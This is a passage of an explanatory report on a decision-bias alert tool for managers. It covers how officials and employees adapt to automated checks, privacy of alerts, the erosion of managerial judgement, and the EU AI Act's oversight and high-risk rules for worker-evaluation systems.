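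Tennis officials' errors shifted in a similar way when players gained the right to challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that shows where the ball landed. Almog and colleagues compared tournaments with and without challenges. When players could challenge, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often for balls up to 20 millimetres in. Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls because they are more embarrassing. A wrong "out" call stops play, so reversing it can force the umpire into a disputed ruling on whether to replay the point. Tournaments were not randomly assigned to allow challenges, but officials also adjusted in this way within matches, after a call was publicly reversed.

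Officials showed no sign of becoming careless because a machine would catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate was 1.1 points lower when calls could be challenged, but the difference was not statistically significant. A tester who looked only at total errors would therefore have missed the main change. Tests of bias alerts should count bad projects continued separately from good projects cancelled.

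A third way to avoid an alert is to change the inputs. In the ABI example, an employee who wants to continue could enter a 79% chance of failure instead of 90%. The expected loss from continuing would then be R$197,500, below the R$200,000 cost of cancelling, and no alert would appear. A tester can look for an unusual number of estimates just under the 80% threshold, or ask someone with no stake in the project for a separate estimate.

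If the tool reads memos, people may change how they write them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, who presented themselves as more analytical when they thought AI was assessing them. In one study, people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they would approach a task. Those who expected AI assessment averaged 6.00 out of 7, and those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.59. These ratings are self-descriptions, not business decisions, but a manager could delete "my instinct is to continue" from a memo and add a calculation made after the decision. The tool would then find less bias in the memo even though the manager had reasoned in the same way.

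The simplest protection is to show each manager's alerts only to that manager, and to give the company only totals for large groups. Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations, expects employees to accept software that scans messages for misconduct where trust is already high, and to see it as "Big Brother" where trust is low (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*). A company unsure how its managers would react could also randomise who sees the alerts, keeping them private to the manager in some teams and showing them to a superior in others.

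### Could the tool weaken managers' own judgement?

In an *Academy of Management Review* article, Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues argue that generative AI can erode what they call managerial phronesis, the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people (summarised in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, 2026). Managers under time pressure let AI do their thinking, so they stop asking questions and seeking other views. They then learn less from their work and depend on AI even more. The researchers call this "epistemic de-skilling".

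Conversely, they say managers who must justify their decisions may use AI to test their assumptions, and may think harder when the AI can't explain its answers.

This theoretical model explains how skill might be lost or gained, but it does not measure how often either happens. It also concerns generative AI in general. ABI responds only after a manager has decided, so it leaves more of the thinking to the manager than a chatbot that drafts the decision, and the risk of losing skill is probably smaller. Switching the tool off for some teams, as in the staged trial, would test the prediction directly.

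A company can follow the model's advice to hold managers accountable and still keep alerts private if it asks managers to explain their reasons to colleagues and never counts their alerts.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion. A tool intended to score managers' biases for their appraisals is therefore probably high-risk, while one that privately alerts a manager to a possible bias in an investment decision probably isn't.

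The examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page support this. A system that scores lawyers' behaviour and uses the score to allocate work is high-risk. A system that assesses progress in voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee is outside the employment category.

The Commission also exempts an audit that uses anonymised data to look for biases in past hiring decisions, because it does not influence any decision. A live alert about a hiring decision would be harder to exempt because it is meant to influence that decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker says a listed system cannot use the exemptions if it profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating a person's work performance. These boundaries are not final, because the European Commission's (2026) draft guidelines on high-risk systems are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret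 the Act with authority.

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply to systems that evaluate workers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A milder duty already requires companies that use any kind of AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

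Even when the oversight duty applies, it may do little to reduce overreliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The employer controls much of the context in which managers use bias alerts, including how much time they have to check an alert and whether a superior can see that they dismissed it.
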